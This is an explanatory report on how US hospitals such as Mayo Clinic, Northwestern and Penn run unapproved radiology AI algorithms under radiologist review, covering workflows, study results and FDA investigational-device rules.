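# Investigational AI in radiology: how hospitals use unapproved image-reading algorithms while radiologists keep the final reading

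## What is an investigational AI readout?

Radiology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A radiologist, a doctor with specialist training in this work, examines the images and signs a written report that the patient's other doctors rely on. The report is the formal interpretation of the scan, and the radiologist is responsible for it. Hospitals now also run image-analysis algorithms on the same scans, most of them built with machine learning. An AI readout is the output of such an algorithm for a scan, such as a warning of possible bleeding in the brain or the volume of a tumour.

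Many of these algorithms are commercial products that a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has authorised for sale, but some are not. In this report, an investigational tool is an algorithm whose safety or effectiveness is still under study and which the responsible regulator has not yet authorised for the use in question. Its outline of a tumour may look the same on screen as one from an authorised tool, so the radiologist has to learn from a label or from training which kind of tool produced it.

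### From the scanner to the signed report

When a patient comes for a chest CT to screen for lung cancer, a technologist runs the scanner. The scanner sends one or more series of cross-sectional images to the hospital's image archive, the picture archiving and communication system (PACS). A message goes out that the scan is complete, and the PACS adds the scan to the radiologist's worklist, the queue of examinations waiting for interpretation. The radiologist opens the scan in the PACS viewer, compares it with any earlier ones, dictates the findings and signs the report.

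*Bringing AI to the clinic* (Leiner, Bennink and colleagues, 2021) describes the platform that University Medical Center Utrecht built to run algorithms within the radiology workflow. When a scan is complete, the platform receives the same message as the worklist. It then checks the labels stored with the images (scanner type, body part, patient's age and series name) against each installed algorithm's entry criteria. For instance, an algorithm that measures brain volume runs only on adult brain MRI that includes a particular kind of three-dimensional series. If the labels match, the platform fetches the images from the archive, runs the algorithm and returns the readout to the PACS or a separate viewer. A radiologist can also start an algorithm manually during a reading, and a researcher can run one on a large batch of stored scans.

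Mistakes can happen before the algorithm analyses any images. If a technologist types the wrong label, the algorithm may not run, or it may run on images it was not meant for. Korfiatis, Kline and colleagues (2024) point out in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in the Radiology Workflow*, an account from the Mayo Clinic, that a user who starts the algorithm by hand may pick the wrong series.

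In the Mayo account, a doctor orders a volume measurement along with the scan, and the algorithm runs in the background once suitable images arrive. The radiologist reviews the result before putting the number in the report. If the result is wrong, the radiologist first corrects it or sends it to a laboratory of image specialists for correction. Correcting it can be difficult because PACS viewers often lack good tools for redrawing an algorithm's outline. In the Utrecht design, the radiologist decides what enters the final report, and no software resolves conflicts between two algorithms' results.

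Korfiatis and colleagues use the screening patient to show a further complication, the incidental finding, which is a possible abnormality unrelated to the reason for the scan. Suppose an algorithm that runs on every chest CT returns an unrequested coronary calcium score of 300, a sign of calcium build-up in the heart's arteries. Someone now has to establish whether the finding is real, whether the patient is already being treated, and who should tell the patient's own doctor. Some tools look for such findings on purpose. PANDA, for example, searches CT scans for pancreatic cancer.

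### Kinds of readout

The simplest readout is a flag, which marks that the scan may contain a particular abnormality. A score is a number or category that expresses how likely, severe or urgent something is. An outline traces the border of an organ or a suspicious area, and a measurement gives a physical quantity such as a diameter or a volume. A draft report gives the radiologist proposed text to edit, either directly or as a structured list of findings that reporting software can turn into text.

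One product often returns several of these. In *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), Qure.ai describes a lung tool that detects nodules (small round spots), characterises their texture and edges, and measures their diameter and volume. A companion heart tool returns a calcium score and places the patient in one of four risk groups. Another company, a2z Radiology AI, sells software in the European Union that covers 182 findings on CT of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. Each finding has a priority category, and the list can be used to draft a report.

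Official device names describe the software's task more than the form of its result. In a December 2025 notice, the FDA distinguishes "triage and notification" software, which alerts staff to a suspected urgent case, from software that assists detection or diagnosis. It lists "medical image analyzers" as another type.

How hard a readout is to check depends largely on its type. A radiologist can lay an outline over the image and see at once if it wrongly includes part of the liver. A radiologist can check a bare risk score only by judging the scan independently. Abnormalities missing from a draft report are hard to catch because there is no sentence to correct.

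### Four modes of use

The same readout can have very different effects on a patient, depending on when the radiologist sees it.

| Mode | When the radiologist sees the readout | What a wrong readout can change |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode (silent trial) | Not while the patient is under care | Only the results of the study |
| Second reading | After recording an opinion of their own | Whether the radiologist revises that opinion |
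| Concurrent reading | While interpreting the images | Where the radiologist looks, and what they conclude |
| Triage | As a change in the order of the worklist | How long the patient waits |

In shadow mode, the algorithm runs on live scans, but the hospital hides its readouts from everyone who treats the patient. Researchers later compare the readouts with the signed reports or the eventual diagnosis. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices places "shadow deployment" between tests on old data and full prospective studies, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Shadow mode can show how accurate an algorithm is on a hospital's own patients, but not how radiologists will respond to the readouts, because they never see them.

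Much of the risk lies in that response. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag. Second reading offers some protection because the radiologist commits to an opinion before seeing the readout, and anyone can later compare the two. However, it requires a second look at the scan. Concurrent reading avoids that extra step but leaves no record of what the radiologist would have concluded alone. Draft reports are nearly always used concurrently, since a draft saves little work once the radiologist has dictated a report.

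Triage can delay the reading of urgent scans, even though the radiologist still reads every scan. If an algorithm misses a haemorrhage, the scan keeps its ordinary place while flagged ones move ahead of it, and Leiner and colleagues note that a score can also move an examination down the list. Triage can also be hard to separate from concurrent reading. The PACS at Utrecht accepts a short explanation beside the priority score, so a radiologist who has read "suspected haemorrhage" in the worklist already knows the readout when opening the images.

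### What authorisation covers

Market authorisation is a regulator's permission to sell a device for a stated use. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three main routes to it in the United States. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route for moderate-risk products, in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which is based on clinical evidence. The European Union's equivalent is the CE mark. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must certify all but the lowest-risk devices before they can carry the mark.

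Regulators authorise an algorithm for a specific use in a specific territory, so whether it is authorised depends on both. Four situations are easy to confuse.

An authorised tool is not investigational when a hospital uses it as labelled. For example, a radiologist may use Qure.ai's lung software to help detect nodules of 4 to 30 millimetres, which is the purpose it is cleared for.

A hospital may also use an authorised tool for a purpose its authorisation doesn't cover, which is called off-label use. The European certificate of a2z Radiology AI covers adults, so a scan of a fifteen-year-old would fall outside it. The software would be the same, but no regulator would have judged its performance in children. If the hospital studied that performance, the tool would be investigational for that use.

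Another category is a vendor's unauthorised tool used in a study. Authorisation depends on location. The a2z drafting software has a European certificate, but the FDA has not cleared it and the company does not sell it in the United States. An American hospital that wanted to test it on patients would have to do so as research, under legal conditions that depend on what the readout may influence. Publicity can obscure whether a tool is authorised. Harrison.ai announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that its report-drafting software had received this designation, which speeds up the agency's dealings with a developer but does not permit sale.

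Finally, an in-house tool is an algorithm that a hospital built and runs for its own patients, and that it may never plan to sell. Korfiatis and colleagues state that the FDA's quality-system rules, which govern how a maker designs, tests and documents a device, apply to in-house AI as well as to commercial products. They add that few health care institutions, compared with vendors, have completed the work needed for clearance.

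An update can move a tool from one category to another. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA generally expects a new submission when a maker changes a device, unless the change follows a plan the agency has already reviewed. A hospital therefore needs to know both which algorithm it is running and which version.

### How many devices have authorisation

Most entries on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices are for radiology. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, of which 1,230 (76%) were for radiology. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, found nearly the same share in the list as of the end of December 2025, with 1,094 radiology records among 1,430 (76.5%). Of those 1,430 records, 96.2% came through the 510(k) route.

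These totals count authorisation records. Golshani and Joseph did not merge repeat clearances of the same device, so the number of distinct products is smaller, but the list also omits some devices that contain AI. Neither total measures how many tools hospitals use, and investigational tools and most in-house tools do not appear in either.

A place on the list also doesn't mean that anyone has shown a benefit to patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every device cleared by early December 2025. The search linked 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and three to studies of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Such a search will miss studies that no record ties to a particular device, but the gap between cleared and tested devices is too wide for missed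 studies to explain much of it. The distinction between authorised and investigational tools is legally real, but it is a much weaker guide to how much is known about a tool's effect on patients.

The newest AI-drafted reports come from generative AI, the technology behind systems that write free text. Mesko found no device using this technology on the list of products authorised in the United States, so these draft reports are a natural place to expect investigational use.

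### Why hospitals do not wait

Some evidence can only come from live use. Leiner and colleagues describe a "catch-22" in which hospitals hesitate to adopt AI without proof that it makes radiologists more productive or patients healthier, but such proof is hard to obtain until hospitals adopt it. ECRI (2026), a non-profit that tests medical devices, also warns that a device that performs well in premarket studies can behave differently across hospitals and patient groups. The Mayo Clinic requires an algorithm to pass a formal validation study before deployment, under an institutional review board (the committee that approves research on people).

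This is a good argument for running unapproved algorithms on current scans, but a weaker one for showing the readouts to radiologists, because researchers can answer most questions about accuracy in shadow mode, with no effect on care. They need visible readouts to study whether the tool changes radiologists' decisions, saves time, or is safe only if someone catches its errors.

Sometimes there is no product to buy. Korfiatis and colleagues write that commercial tools almost never answer complex clinical questions and tend to target a single calculation or decision, so hospitals with the staff and equipment build their own. The selection of products also varies by country. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, an October 2025 petition claimed that the AI tools available in the United States cover fewer findings than those available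 in Europe. This claim supported the petition's request to exempt several types of radiology software from premarket review. The FDA refused in April 2026 for reasons that included variable performance and the risk of false results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

Hospitals are also short of staff. Korfiatis and colleagues list relieving shortages and burnout among the aims of AI developers, but they give no figures showing that the tools do this. They also report that the tools can add work, because when an algorithm fails or returns poor output, the radiologist has to find and fix the error in addition to reading the scan.

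## How do hospitals run unapproved imaging algorithms in live care?

Three hospital systems in the United States have published detailed accounts of running their own algorithms on patients' scans. Mayo Clinic runs 17, most of which outline organs or blood vessels. Northwestern Medicine in Chicago drafts X-ray reports with a model built from its own archive, and the University of Pennsylvania measures liver fat on abdominal CT. All three report that a person checks the output before it informs care, but they arrange that check differently and don't always record it.

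None of the three accounts states whether the FDA has authorised the software. An "internally developed" algorithm may still be authorised, because a hospital can seek clearance for its own algorithm just as a company can. Korfiatis and colleagues note that few institutions have done so, so most of these algorithms probably lacked authorisation.

### Mayo Clinic: automatic routing and a limited rollout

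*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a Mayo team that has built and released imaging algorithms since 2019. Its 17 algorithms run more than 10,000 times in an average week. Five process images, for example by removing noise from a CT scan, and the other 12 outline anatomy, in some cases adding measurements. An algorithm for body composition (the amounts of fat and muscle in the body) accounts for 8,158 of the weekly runs, or nearly four-fifths, while three others run four times a week or less.

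Mayo selects scans by their image labels, much as the Utrecht platform does. The team writes the routing rules before launching an algorithm. A program called DEWEY then runs the algorithm on every matching series without a request. The results are usually ready when the radiologist needs them.

Doctors can order two of the algorithms, but the analysis runs only if the radiologist who plans the scan chooses an imaging protocol that includes the series the algorithm needs. If the radiologist chooses that protocol for another reason, the images still go to the algorithm automatically, and it can produce a readout that no doctor requested.

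New algorithms begin with a limited rollout. The team first checks that the routing rules select the right images and that the computers return results quickly enough. Volunteer radiologists then use the algorithm in their ordinary work, as part of a prospective study of whether it performs as expected and meets a clinical need. If the team judges it safe and effective, it releases the algorithm to all users, typically starting at one site. ARCTIC, which identifies and classifies kidney tumours, has been in limited rollout since April 2024 and runs about 59 times a week.

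The volunteer stage exposes an algorithm to real working conditions while few people depend on it. However, volunteers are probably more interested in the tool than their colleagues are, and perhaps more alert to its mistakes. Cook and colleagues do not say how many volunteers there are or what results an algorithm must achieve to pass, so it is hard to judge how demanding this stage is.

### The review screen, and the algorithms without one

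Four of Mayo's algorithms send their results to ROCKET, an image viewer that the hospital built. One of them measures the kidneys and liver in patients with polycystic disease, in which cysts enlarge these organs. The radiologist sees the algorithm's outline with the resulting volumes and chooses one of three buttons:

- **Accept** sends the result to the PACS. The radiologist can then edit the measurements and add them to the dictated report, which attributes them to AI.
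- **Rework** sends the images to imaging specialists, who correct the outline with clinical software.
- **Reject** turns the result down, usually because the images are too noisy to measure.

Another four algorithms send their outlines to the imaging specialists first. The specialists correct them before a clinician inspects them or anyone uses them to make three-dimensional pictures or printed models for surgical planning or patient education. These are probably the four marked "3D laboratory" on Mayo's list. Those four outline the aorta, the arteries supplying the brain, the shoulder socket and donors' kidneys.

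Cook and colleagues write that "appropriate personnel" review the output of the remaining nine algorithms, but that Mayo captures no formal record of the review. People may well be checking this output carefully. Several of the nine are probably image-processing algorithms, and a radiologist who reads a denoised scan is looking directly at the algorithm's output, with no outline to accept or reject.

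Even so, without that record, Mayo may be unable to establish who checked a readout that later turns out to be wrong, or whether anyone did. It also cannot calculate how often reviewers correct or discard an algorithm's results, so it could miss a gradual decline in quality. It depends instead on staff to file a support ticket when they notice an error, and a month without tickets could mean either that the algorithm worked well or that nobody looked closely.

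The gap is smaller when measured by runs than by the count of nine out of 17, because the body-composition algorithm uses ROCKET. But the number of runs is a poor measure of the number of reviews, because the system processes matching scans whether or not anyone needs the result. Radiologists can also view and use a result in ROCKET without pressing a button. A click doesn't prove that someone scrutinised the result either, since one new user responded to body-composition results by mistake while working on another algorithm's results.

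### Northwestern: a draft of the whole report

Researchers often test report-drafting models on stored scans, where mistakes cannot affect care. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) tested a model built with Mayo Clinic data this way, on 600 past examinations. Nine radiologists reviewed the model's reports and the original ones without knowing which were which. They found 97.4% of the model's sentences acceptable, compared with 97.8% in the original reports.

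Northwestern used AI-drafted X-ray reports in live care. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied the use of these drafts across a 12-hospital system between November 2023 and April 2024. The team trained the model on about 4.2 million of Northwestern's past X-ray examinations. The model is small enough that a single graphics processor, costing about $4 an hour, can draft reports for the entire health system.

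When a technologist finishes an X-ray, a server receives a message and downloads the images. It looks up the reason for the exam and finds the patient's most recent earlier X-ray of the same body part. The model usually writes a draft within three seconds, and the server places it in the reporting software. A radiologist who wants the draft selects a template by hand or by voice, edits the text and signs the report. A database logs the draft, its use, the final report and the time taken.

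Huang and colleagues report in their supplement that only attending radiologists, who have finished their training, could use the drafts. Northwestern introduced the drafts gradually by location and specialty. Other doctors could not see them, although they can see trainees' preliminary reports. Each user had to attest that they had interpreted the images independently and amended the draft as needed.

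These rules kept unchecked drafts away from the doctors treating the patient. They could not ensure that the radiologist formed an opinion before reading the draft, which was nearly always ready when the radiologist opened the examination. This was concurrent reading, and the attestation was the radiologist's own statement that their reading was independent.

Radiologists changed the drafts considerably, with a median number of word changes equal to 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. Some edits changed only the style, but others changed the findings. In one example, the model described the joint spaces of a painful knee as preserved, and the radiologist replaced this with mild narrowing and arthritis in all three compartments of the joint.

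These figures fit poorly with the hospital's publicity. Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before* (2025) describes the drafts as "95% complete", without explaining how completeness was measured, and as written in each radiologist's own style. But according to the supplement, the team gave the model one standard radiologist's name for all chest X-rays and another for the rest, to keep the format uniform.

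### Time saved and errors found

The main comparison covered 23,960 radiographs (X-ray examinations). Radiologists had used the model's draft for half of them. The other half came from the same radiologists' most recent work before they first used the model, and had the same mix of chest and other X-rays.

| Measure | Without the draft | With the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | 11,980 | 11,980 |
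| Estimated mean documentation time | 189.2 seconds | 159.8 seconds |
| Reports with a later correction | 16 (0.13%) | 17 (0.14%) |
| Reports in the blinded quality review | 400 | 400 |

The 29.4-second difference is a saving of 15.5%. It is a statistical estimate that allows for differences between radiologists, with a wide margin of error of 21.5 seconds either way. The effect remained when the researchers left out any one radiologist.

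The time saved varied widely among the 22 radiologists, and seven were slower with the model. The heaviest user saved less than three seconds per reading over 3,267 readings, while the second heaviest saved nearly a minute per reading over 2,993. Huang and colleagues put the total saving at just over 63 hours, or about 19 seconds per reading, and the second-heaviest user accounts for about 49 of those hours. A hospital could therefore save much more or much less time than the average, depending on which radiologists used the model.

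Samir Abboud, Northwestern's chief of emergency radiology and an author of the study, says in the university's release that the tool "doubled our efficiency". According to Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*, his time per report fell from as little as 75 seconds to about 45, a 40% reduction. Other radiologists may not see the same gain. Huang and colleagues also disclose that eight of the study's 14 authors had pending patent applications, which gave them a stake in the product.

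The researchers drew 800 reports at random to assess quality, half of them model-assisted. Reviewing radiologists interpreted each X-ray themselves and then scored the report from 1 to 4 for clinical accuracy, without knowing who had signed it or whether a draft was involved. No radiologist reviewed their own work. Neither the accuracy scores nor the overall text quality scores differed significantly between the two groups.

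This is reassuring about ordinary quality but is weaker evidence about rare, serious errors. An error that drafts added to one report in 1,000 would probably not appear among 400 model-assisted reports. The reviewers gave unanimous accuracy scores in only 61.4% of cases, and that much disagreement makes small differences harder to detect. The count of later corrections covers far more reports but includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and corrected.

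### What the comparison cannot show

Radiologists chose when to use the draft template, whereas the earlier readings were consecutive. If they used drafts mainly for straightforward X-rays, their reading times would have fallen even if the drafts saved no work. Comparing chest X-rays only with other chest X-rays removes just part of this problem, because some take far longer to read than others.

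In a before-and-after comparison, the effects of other changes in the department can also be mistaken for effects of the tool. To address this, Huang and colleagues included a control group of radiologists who did not use the model. The control group's average time rose from 184 to 194 seconds, which was not a statistically significant change, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation. The control group cannot correct for how users chose their scans or for differences between radiologists who adopted the tool and those who did not.

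The design also cannot show how a draft changed a radiologist's judgement, because that would require two readings of the same X-ray, one with the draft and one without. The study therefore could not count abnormalities that a radiologist would have reported alone but missed after reading a draft that left them out. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest double reading as a remedy.

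*From Bench to Bedside* (2025), a prospective study of AI-drafted chest X-ray reports, randomly assigned six radiologists to work with or without the drafts. Junior radiologists could edit the text, and senior doctors signed it. Random assignment can't reliably balance groups this small, so one unusually fast reader could account for much of a difference in time between them. A stronger design would show or hide the draft at random for each scan, so that every radiologist worked many times under both conditions.

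### The pneumothorax flags that nobody saw

Northwestern also tested whether the drafts could be used to identify urgent cases. A second program searched each draft for mentions of pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung. The program excluded cases that the draft described as tiny or improving, and used the patient's records to exclude those that doctors probably knew about, such as cases following recent chest surgery.

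This program ran in shadow mode from February to April 2024. It screened 97,651 radiographs and flagged 78, and the signed reports confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of those. The researchers also searched all the reports for unexpected pneumothoraces that had led a radiologist to notify the patient's doctors. The program had flagged 24 of the 33 they found, a sensitivity of 72.7%. In eight of the nine cases it missed, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain.

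The program correctly left unflagged 99.9% of the X-rays without a confirmed pneumothorax, a measure called specificity. High specificity is limited evidence of good performance, because a program that never flagged anything would have scored 100%. The 22 flags with no confirmed pneumothorax are a better indication of the burden on staff, at about one false alarm every three or four days across the health system.

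Both figures measure the model against the signed report, so a correct flag would count as a false alarm if the radiologist had overlooked the pneumothorax. Some of the radiologists were also editing drafts from the same model, so the reports were not a fully independent check on it.

The flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists notified the patient's doctors after a median of 24.5 minutes. In one flagged case, an emergency department sent a patient home after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and staff called the patient back six hours later. In another, the care team noticed the pneumothorax 11 hours after the X-ray, only after the patient's oxygen level had fallen.

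In shadow mode, radiologists see neither the algorithm's correct warnings nor its errors. Withholding the warnings is easier to defend at the start of a trial, when nobody knows how reliable they are, than after months of good results. Northwestern Medicine tells patients on its website that the system quickly alerts radiologists to serious findings. The system did not send these alerts during the study, although the hospital may have turned them on since.

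### Extending the drafts to CT

Northwestern's researchers later studied drafts for CT, which produces many more images than an X-ray. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) describes their conference presentation, which covered 52,230 scans. About 41% were of the brain, 35% of the abdomen and pelvis, and 21% of the chest. Radiologists again chose whether to use a draft.

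The researchers compared readings made with a draft between January and April 2025 to a random sample of the same radiologists' readings from just before. They estimated that drafts saved 5.7 minutes a report, or nearly a quarter of reporting time. The rate of later corrections did not differ. The average saving was again far below the figure in the university's release, which had mentioned unpublished gains of "up to 80%" in follow-on work.

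Saving several minutes on a CT scan matters more to a busy department than saving half a minute on an X-ray, but the evidence for it is weaker. Carey doesn't mention a control group or a blinded review of accuracy. A CT scan also has more places where a radiologist could miss something the draft omits, so the lack of a quality review matters more here than it would for X-rays.

### Pennsylvania: a measurement the radiologist has to request

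The University of Pennsylvania chose a task with little at stake if the software failed. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that looks for excess liver fat on abdominal CT scans made without contrast dye. Most of these patients were having the scan for another reason, and their radiologists did not need the algorithm's result to provide care.

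When a technologist marks a scan as complete, the archive checks its billing code and the PACS sends the images to a cloud server over a private connection. Software on the server checks that the patient received no contrast dye and that the image slices are suitable. The algorithm then outlines the liver and spleen and calculates each organ's brightness in Hounsfield units, the standard CT scale. Because fat makes the liver look darker, the report template suggests a fatty liver if the liver measures below 40 units or more than 10 units below the spleen.

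The radiologist can check the measurement against coloured outlines laid over the scan. Measurements enter the report only if the radiologist calls up a template with a dictation command. This is a safer default than a draft report, because the tool's measurements stay out if the radiologist ignores it.

Over 60 days, 784 of 3,178 eligible scans, about a quarter, had a readout available for the radiologist's report. A search of hospital records identified the eligible scans by their billing codes, and 2,697 of them reached the server. The software rejected 1,706 of these because the slices were too thick, too thin or uneven. The algorithm completed its analysis of the remaining 991, but network faults stopped 207 of the results from reaching the radiologist's software.

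The rejections were partly a safety measure, since the developers had not tested the algorithm on such images. The lost results were simply failures, and would have been much more serious if radiologists had relied on the tool to find urgent disease. In response, the team scheduled server restarts and began adding automatic alerts and backup connections.

Chatterjee and colleagues show that the system could deliver results in an average of 2.8 minutes. They do not report how often radiologists used the template or rejected an outline, or whether any patient received treatment as a result. They note that diagnosing fatty liver early could help some patients, but screening could also lead to overdiagnosis.

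### What the ethics approvals covered

| Deployment | Regulatory status in the source | Ethics approval in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic, 17 algorithms | Not stated | Not stated |
| Northwestern, X-ray drafts and flags | Not stated | IRB approval, with patient consent waived |
| Northwestern, CT drafts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pennsylvania, liver fat | Not stated | IRB exemption |

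Huang and colleagues write that further evaluation of the pneumothorax flags may "lay the groundwork for regulatory approval", which is the closest they come to addressing authorisation. The university's release describes the Northwestern tool as in the early stages of commercialisation. Both remarks suggest that the tool did not yet have market authorisation, but neither states its legal status.

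The two ethics decisions were limited in scope. Northwestern's IRB waived consent because collecting the data posed minimal risk to patients, but that reason does not address the risk that a wrong draft could mislead the radiologist. Pennsylvania's IRB exempted the project because the researchers were reviewing past data with patients' identities removed. A steering committee of radiologists and information technology staff had approved the live deployment.

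Mayo's account covers monitoring after release, which may explain why it does not mention ethics approval. Korfiatis and colleagues describe an earlier validation stage at Mayo that takes place under an IRB. Cook and colleagues do not say which of the 17 algorithms went through that stage.

SimonMed (2026), a chain of outpatient imaging centres, calls its chest X-ray drafting software an "investigational model", but its announcement does not describe radiologists using the drafts to care for patients. The company adapted the model with more than 150,000 of its own examinations and tested it on consecutive patients from 143 centres. Sensitivity for lung nodules rose from 62.6% to 80.8%, while specificity fell modestly.

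## What does United States law require before an unapproved readout may inform care?

In the United States, software that analyses a medical image is legally a medical device, even if it only advises a radiologist. A hospital can study an unauthorised device on patients under federal rules that set out three routes, depending on the risk. The lightest route requires no application to the FDA, as long as another diagnostic method confirms what the algorithm finds. At least one large hospital system accepts the radiologist's own reading as that confirmation, which can allow a study with visible readouts to proceed without FDA review.

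### Why advice from an image counts as a device

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The exclusion has four criteria, which the agency interprets in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or certain signals such as a heart tracing.
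2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Software must meet all four criteria. Image-analysis software fails the first, so it doesn't help a hospital to argue that its algorithm meets the fourth because the radiologist has the scan open and can overrule the readout. The FDA applies the first criterion broadly, to software that enhances an image, measures a structure or calculates the size of a suspected nodule. By that standard, all 17 of Mayo's algorithms appear to be devices, including those that only remove noise from images, as does Pennsylvania's liver-fat measurement.

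The FDA issued this version of the guidance on 29 January 2026 to make a minor correction to the version from three weeks earlier. Guidance does not bind hospitals or the agency. However, the criterion on image analysis comes from the Cures Act itself, so a hospital cannot avoid it by disagreeing with the FDA's interpretation.

### The three routes for a study

Part 812 of the federal device regulations covers clinical investigations of whether a device is safe or effective. The main permission it provides is the investigational device exemption (IDE), so named because it exempts the device from laws against moving unapproved products between states, according to Northwestern University IRB's *Guidance on Use of Investigational Medical Devices in Human Subjects Research* (2025).

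A significant-risk study needs approval from both the FDA and an IRB before it starts. Mass General Brigham's *Guidance for Deploying Medical Image-based Software* lists four kinds of device that can put a study in this category: implants, life-support devices, devices of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease, and a catch-all for other devices. In each case, the device must also present a potential for serious risk to the participant's health, safety or welfare. An image-reading algorithm is most likely to qualify under the third, because a missed haemorrhage or cancer can do serious harm.

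If the risk is not significant, the study needs only the IRB's approval, and the regulation treats it as though it already had an approved IDE. The duties that remain fall largely on the sponsor, the person or organisation that starts the study. For an in-house tool, this is usually the hospital or one of its radiologists. Under eCFR's *§ 812.2 Applicability*, the government's online edition of the rule, the sponsor must do the following:

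- label the device as investigational
- explain to the IRB why the risk is not significant
- ensure that participants give informed consent, unless the IRB may waive it
- monitor the study, keep records and file reports
- refrain from promoting the device.

The FDA can still step in and demand a full application.

The sponsor proposes a risk category, and the IRB accepts or rejects it at a full meeting. If the FDA has already decided the category, its decision is final. Northwestern University's IRB tells its members to judge the device's proposed use in the study, not the device alone. A stroke algorithm could therefore pose little risk while its readouts stay hidden, but significant risk once it changes the order in which radiologists read scans.

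*FDA AI/ML Enabled Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*, a set of slides from the University of Kentucky (Smith, 2024), reproduces a chart of features that raise or lower risk. Life-threatening disease, urgent decisions, image inputs and logic that nobody can follow raise it, while a professional user lowers it. An image-reading algorithm for radiologists therefore has at least one feature that raises risk and one that lowers it.

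The least demanding route exempts a diagnostic device from almost all of part 812 if the sponsor follows a labelling rule and the testing meets four conditions. The testing must be non-invasive, must not require a risky invasive procedure to take a sample, must not introduce energy into the patient by design, and must not rely on the device "without confirmation of the diagnosis by another, medically established diagnostic product or procedure".

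An algorithm easily meets the first three if it runs on a scan the patient is having anyway, since it takes no sample and adds no radiation. The fourth is harder to apply because its wording suits laboratory tests better than image analysis. A laboratory can run a new test on blood left over from an established one, and the doctor can act on the established result. In radiology, the established procedure is usually a person looking at the same image as the algorithm.

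An exempt study still needs IRB review, and the FDA's consent rules still apply. The word "exempt" causes confusion because IRBs also use it for a category of low-risk research under the Common Rule, the general federal standard for research on people. Pennsylvania exempted the liver-fat project, for instance, because it used de-identified past data. But FDA regulations do not distinguish between identifiable and de-identified data, as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) points out in *Research Involving Super Intelligence* (federal agencies now use that term for AI). NIH adds that researchers may need IRB review even while training a model. Pennsylvania's reason may therefore be sufficient under the Common Rule, but it doesn't settle what the FDA's rules require.

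### How two institutions interpret "confirmation"

A draft document from Mass General Brigham, a hospital system based in Boston, gives researchers two examples of how a study could meet the fourth condition. In one, the algorithm runs in shadow mode and doctors make the diagnosis in the usual way. In the other, the radiologist can see the readout and choose whether to use it, and the study plan describes how the radiologist "is reminded to use his/her independent clinical judgement". Researchers should also provide any evidence that their department does not use such software without human oversight, and the IRB decides each case.

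These examples offer very different protection. In shadow mode, the readout cannot affect the diagnosis. In the other example, the hospital shows the radiologist the readout and asks them not to rely on it. That request produces no separate result to compare with the algorithm's. Northwestern's attestation has the same weakness.

The second example also fits poorly with Mass General Brigham's own flowchart, which requires a risk decision for any algorithm that will "aid, or improve, or otherwise impact clinical diagnosis". A hospital would have little reason to show radiologists a readout it did not expect to aid diagnosis. A researcher could therefore qualify for the exemption under the text but not under the flowchart.

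The University of Kentucky is more cautious. Smith's slides suggest limiting the exemption to studies that use existing images or data, do not interact with patients, and send no data to a software company. The slides describe a case in which the results never go back to the patients or their clinicians.

Under these limits, a study would not qualify if the treating radiologist sees the readout. Even shadow mode is a borderline case because, although clinicians do not receive the results, the scans do not yet exist when the study begins.

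Kentucky's limits are not in the regulation, and the slides present them as suggestions. They spare the IRB from having to decide whether a radiologist's look at the image counts as confirmation. A study that loses the exemption under these limits needs a risk decision at a full IRB meeting and must meet the duties listed above, but it needs an FDA application only if the risk is significant. That seems a reasonable amount of extra work for a tool whose readouts radiologists will see.

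### Can a second look at the same image confirm a readout?

The radiologist's reading arguably satisfies the rule, which does not require a different image. The reading is a medically established procedure, separate from the algorithm, and the patient would have had it anyway.

Radiologists can check many readouts themselves. If an algorithm flags a fracture, the radiologist can look at the spot and see whether the bone is broken. If the Pennsylvania software reports a liver brightness of 35 Hounsfield units, the radiologist can measure the liver with the viewer's ordinary tools and compare the two numbers.

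The argument fails when the radiologist cannot see the finding. Suppose an algorithm assigns a high probability of pancreatic cancer to a CT scan, but the pancreas looks normal to the radiologist, so their reading does not confirm the readout. The radiologist could disregard the readout, which meets the condition but misses any cancers that only the algorithm can detect. The radiologist could instead recommend another test, such as a scan with contrast dye or a biopsy. That test could confirm the finding, but the patient would undergo it only because of an unauthorised readout. Treating the patient based on the readout alone would breach the condition.

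Disregarding the readout and ordering another test are both consistent with the exemption, but they expose the patient to very different risks. An IRB that asks only whether some form of confirmation exists could miss this difference.

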